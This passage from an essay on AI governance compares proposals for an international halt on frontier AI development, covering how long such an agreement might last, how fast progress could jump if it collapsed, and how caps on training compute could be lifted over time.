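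These are the guesses of one person, who helped design the plan that comes out best. If they are right, a crude halt is much better than none. MIRI's draft falls between the two slowdowns, because the technical staff could grant exceptions for safety evaluations. An international body that granted many exceptions would produce something like Plan A.

Scher and colleagues reply that their agreement would allow a long halt but not require one, and that leaders would need time for other problems anyway. It is also reasonable to leave some decisions to people who will know more, as Finke's plan does. But whoever drafts a halt still has to make sure those people learn something in the meantime.

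A long halt also has to survive. Plan A's co-author reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years, and thinks this makes a complete shutdown worse than Plan A. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of lasting thirty years would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

The risk might fall as inspectors gained experience and governments got used to the rules. But anyone who thinks alignment will take decades has to explain why this agreement would last longer than most of its rivals expect.

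An abrupt end could also bring the explosive advance that Bostrom warned about. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Plan A, which would hold back software while the world kept building chips. The AI Futures Project expects computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the plan collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

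Plan A proposes putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each rival could easily destroy the other's. Forethought, a research group, doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return and might fall further behind.

Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Better software could leak to secret projects more easily than chips could. But a government that changed its mind could add chips later, whereas it would be very reluctant to destroy data centres it had already built.

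MIRI's draft is less exposed to this danger, because it restricts research and lets the council cap chip production. How much less depends on whether the research ban works. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year through a five-year halt, a company that then repeated Grok 4's training run would get the equivalent of

5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

today. If the ban slowed progress to 12 per cent a year, the same run would be worth less than twice as much as it is now.

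Governments could make the jump less sudden by raising the ceiling gradually. If they tripled it every year, it would rise from 10^24 operations to the size of Grok 4's training run in between five and six years. This would help only if the halt ended by agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that it might not. They write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.
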